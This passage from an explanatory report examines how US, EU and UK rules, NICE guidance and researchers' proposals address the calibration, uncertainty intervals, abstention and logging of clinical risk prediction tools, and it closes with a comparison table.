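Its third argument is that FDA rules and a federal rule against discrimination in health care already cover safety. But many predictive tools in record systems fall outside FDA review. The discrimination rule requires hospitals and other providers to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use traits such as race, sex or age and to reduce the risk of discrimination. A model that estimates every patient's risk at twice its true value could easily meet that requirement.

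Hospitals can still write the 31 facts into their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic advises. A large hospital group can probably insist on this and on calibration results. A small rural hospital has less bargaining power and may have nobody on staff to read the answers.

### Europe and Britain

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies emergency patient triage systems as high-risk. AI that is part of a medical device is also high-risk if the device needs an outside assessment. Developers of high-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state in the instructions both that level and the metrics used to measure it. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover performance for specific groups and help users interpret the output. Hospitals must monitor the system in use and have a competent person oversee it.

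The articles on accuracy and instructions don't mention calibration, so a developer could arguably comply by declaring an AUC of 0.80. A regulator would have a stronger case under the duty to help users interpret the output. If a system shows a number between 0 and 100, the developer would find it hard to justify instructions that don't explain whether the number is a probability.

These duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for systems on the list and in August 2027 for AI in medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. A hospital buying a triage tool should therefore confirm which date applies to the tool and ask for the contract to include the performance figures, rather than rely on the Act.

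In Britain, software with a medical purpose comes under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency enforces. Manufacturers must show that a device performs as they intend and is acceptably safe. Since June 2025 they have also had stronger duties to collect evidence on devices in use and report serious incidents. These general duties include no set standard for calibration or for intervals. Incident reports are also a poor way to find miscalibration, because if a patient with a stated risk of 10% dies, that death alone doesn't show whether the true risk was 10% or 20%.

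### Clinical guidelines that restrict scores

Some clinical guidelines advise against using predictions at all. In its 2022 guideline on self-harm, NICE, which advises the health service in England, tells staff not to use risk tools or scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm. It also tells them not to use these tools, or categories such as "low risk", to decide who gets treatment or who goes home. Instead, it asks staff to assess what the person needs and how to keep them safe. The guideline makes no exception for AI. NICE guidelines aren't legally binding, but clinicians who depart from them may have to explain why.

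Low base rates are one reason for this advice. Suppose that 5 of every 1,000 people who come to hospital after harming themselves die by suicide within a year. A tool that flags 80% of those who will die and 20% of the others would flag 203 people, of whom 4 would die. One of the 797 people it did not flag would also die. The risk in the flagged group is about 2%, so the label "high risk" would be wrong for almost everyone who received it.

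The tool in this example is informative, since people it flags have about 16 times the risk of people it doesn't. NICE's advice makes sense because of how staff would use the result. Talking to someone about their safety does little harm and can help a great deal, so the threshold for offering it should be very low. Staff could take a "low risk" label as a reason to withhold help that the person should get either way. The same argument would not apply to allocating the last ventilator, where someone has to go without.

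Guidelines can also limit when doctors make a prediction. European guidelines on care after cardiac arrest advise doctors to wait at least 72 hours before concluding that a comatose patient will have a poor neurological outcome, and to look for agreement between several tests. This protects patients from the early withdrawal of life support described above, without requiring doctors to state the risk in a particular way.

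### Chatbot developers' promises

OpenAI's Model Spec, a published document on how its models should behave, directs them to express uncertainty when it would or should affect what the user does. By default they should do this in everyday language, with numbers if the user asks for them or the context calls for it. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says Claude should have calibrated uncertainty and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has.

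These commitments address the right quality, but they state the companies' aims and set no measurable standard. Neither sets a maximum calibration error, requires a test on patients or specifies a consequence for missing the target. They also concern the model's confidence in its statements, not a patient's risk.

A more useful commitment would be to publish results for each new model on a defined outcome in a defined group of patients. For example, a company could report how often people went to hospital within three days of its chatbot advising them to stay at home. The company would need users' consent and a link to hospital records, which is a serious obstacle, but medical researchers deal with it regularly.

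### Local calibration checks

Several researchers want stricter standards. Kelly, in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, proposes that developers explicitly promise that the stated probabilities are reliable, that they hold for the relevant groups of patients, and that the system reports more uncertainty on unfamiliar data. For each promise, the two sides would agree on the evidence, who checks it and what counts as a breach. For instance, a hospital might suspend a tool if its calibration error rose significantly above the level at launch.

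Kelly acknowledges that many of these measures have no accepted threshold. Statistical significance is a poor substitute because it depends heavily on the number of patients. Suppose a model gives every patient a 10% risk of death and the true risk rises to 15%. A unit with 50 patients a year would get a statistically significant result in only about one year in five. A hospital group with 5,000 patients would usually detect a rise from 10% to 11%, which may not change any decisions. A better rule would specify the size of error that matters for the decision and require enough patients to detect it.

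Checking calibration more often and in more patient groups also creates more false alarms. If a hospital tests six groups every month at the usual 5% significance level, it should expect three or four false alarms a year from a perfectly calibrated model. With 20 such models it would have about 70 a year, and staff would soon start to ignore them, as nurses do with unreliable alerts. Testing less often and combining several months of data would reduce the number.

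Small hospitals can't produce a full calibration curve in a reasonable time. A four-bed intensive care unit that is always full, with an average stay of four days, treats about 365 patients a year. It would need nearly seven years to reach the required 2,500 or so patients, and by then the treatments and the model would probably have changed. If every hospital had to validate every model alone, small hospitals would either run meaningless tests or have no models. It would make more sense for the developer to pool results from similar hospitals, and for each hospital to compare its total deaths with the total predicted.

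### Intervals by default

Riley and colleagues want uncertainty quantified for every model. A rule could require developers to do this and to give hospitals the uncertainty intervals, without making staff show them to every patient.

Repeating the development hundreds of times takes little computing for regression models but could take a lot for large machine learning models. Riley and colleagues acknowledge this problem with the bootstrap when data sets are big or the method is deep learning. A rule could allow methods that need less computing if the developer shows that they give similar results on a smaller version of the model. It shouldn't allow a developer to leave out the interval because the model is complicated, since complex models can be the least stable.

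Developers would also have an incentive to choose the method that gives the narrowest interval, so the rule would have to specify which sources of error the interval must account for.

### A duty to abstain

A system could withhold its estimate when it has too little evidence about a patient. Riley and colleagues accept that a doctor and patient may reasonably decide not to use a model whose estimate is very uncertain. Kelly would have the software itself pass unfamiliar cases to a person.

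Each time a tool abstains, someone has more work to do. On the earlier ward with 249 alerts per 1,000 patients, a tool that also sent an alert for the 5% of patients it couldn't assess would send 50 more, an increase of a fifth. It could instead show "no estimate" on the chart without sending an alert. But it would have to show something, because staff who are used to alerts may assume that a patient without one is safe. The FDA describes this kind of mistake, in which people fail to act because the software didn't prompt them.

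The duty would also affect some groups more than others. In the kidney injury example, a tool that abstained whenever its interval was too wide would abstain more often for Asian patients than for White patients. Abstaining is better than giving them unreliable numbers, but they would still benefit less from the tool. A regulator that allowed abstention should therefore require developers to report how often it happens in each group, and to collect more data on the groups where it is common.

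### Logged forecasts

Storing predictions is easy, as the 5 million scores from Minnesota suggest. Finding out what happened to the patients takes more work, especially when the prediction is about independence after six months and the patient has gone home. Someone also has to record whether doctors limited treatment, because simply comparing predictions with deaths would make the self-fulfilling predictions described earlier look accurate.

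The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, and hospitals to keep those logs for at least six months. The logs would help an investigator reconstruct a recent case, but six months is too short to check a forecast of one-year survival. The Act doesn't require anyone to score the forecasts. A regulator that wanted to score them should compare each model's Brier score with the score from assigning the average risk to each of the same patients, since the raw score depends on the death rate.

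Logs can also record how human reviewers change a system's decisions. Nonalgorithmic describes a pilot in which Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, uses AI to review requests for treatment. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised the share to 84%, so reviewers approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. Although the pilot isn't about prognosis, a hospital could use logs in the same way to learn how often doctors overrule a predicted risk and how often they are right to do so.

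Hospitals may resist keeping a log because it can become evidence in a lawsuit. If it shows that a model underestimated the risk for months, a family could ask why nobody acted. But a hospital without a log can't show that its staff behaved reasonably given what they saw. Kelly's contract deliberately omits liability, which makes it easier to adopt but doesn't settle who pays when a promise is not kept. American law already gives some confidentiality to analyses that hospitals send to recognised patient safety organisations, and lawmakers could extend similar protection to routine calibration checks. The individual patient's record, including the risk that staff saw, should remain available to the patient or family.

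### Required, recommended and absent

The table covers the American, European and British rules discussed above, as of early December 2026. The EU duties apply only once the high-risk rules take effect.

| Requirement | Binding rule | Recommendation or voluntary promise |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose how a tool was validated and performs | US certified record software, until 28 December 2026; EU high-risk systems | TRIPOD+AI; FDA, for software outside device rules |
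| Report calibration specifically | None | TRIPOD+AI; Kelly |
| Report performance in subgroups | EU high-risk systems, where appropriate | TRIPOD+AI; FDA; Kelly |
| Show which of a patient's data are missing | None specific | FDA |
| Calculate an interval for each patient's risk | None | Riley and colleagues |
| Choose a sample size for precise individual risks | None | Riley and colleagues |
| Check calibration at each hospital | None specific; EU hospitals must monitor high-risk systems in general | Kelly |
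| Abstain when evidence is too weak | None | Kelly |
| Keep logs | EU high-risk systems, at least six months | Nonalgorithmic, for hospitals' own reviews |
| Score logged forecasts against outcomes | None | Kelly, through monitoring of calibration |
| Avoid risk tools for predicting suicide | None | NICE |
| Express calibrated confidence in a chatbot's answers | None specific | OpenAI and Anthropic |
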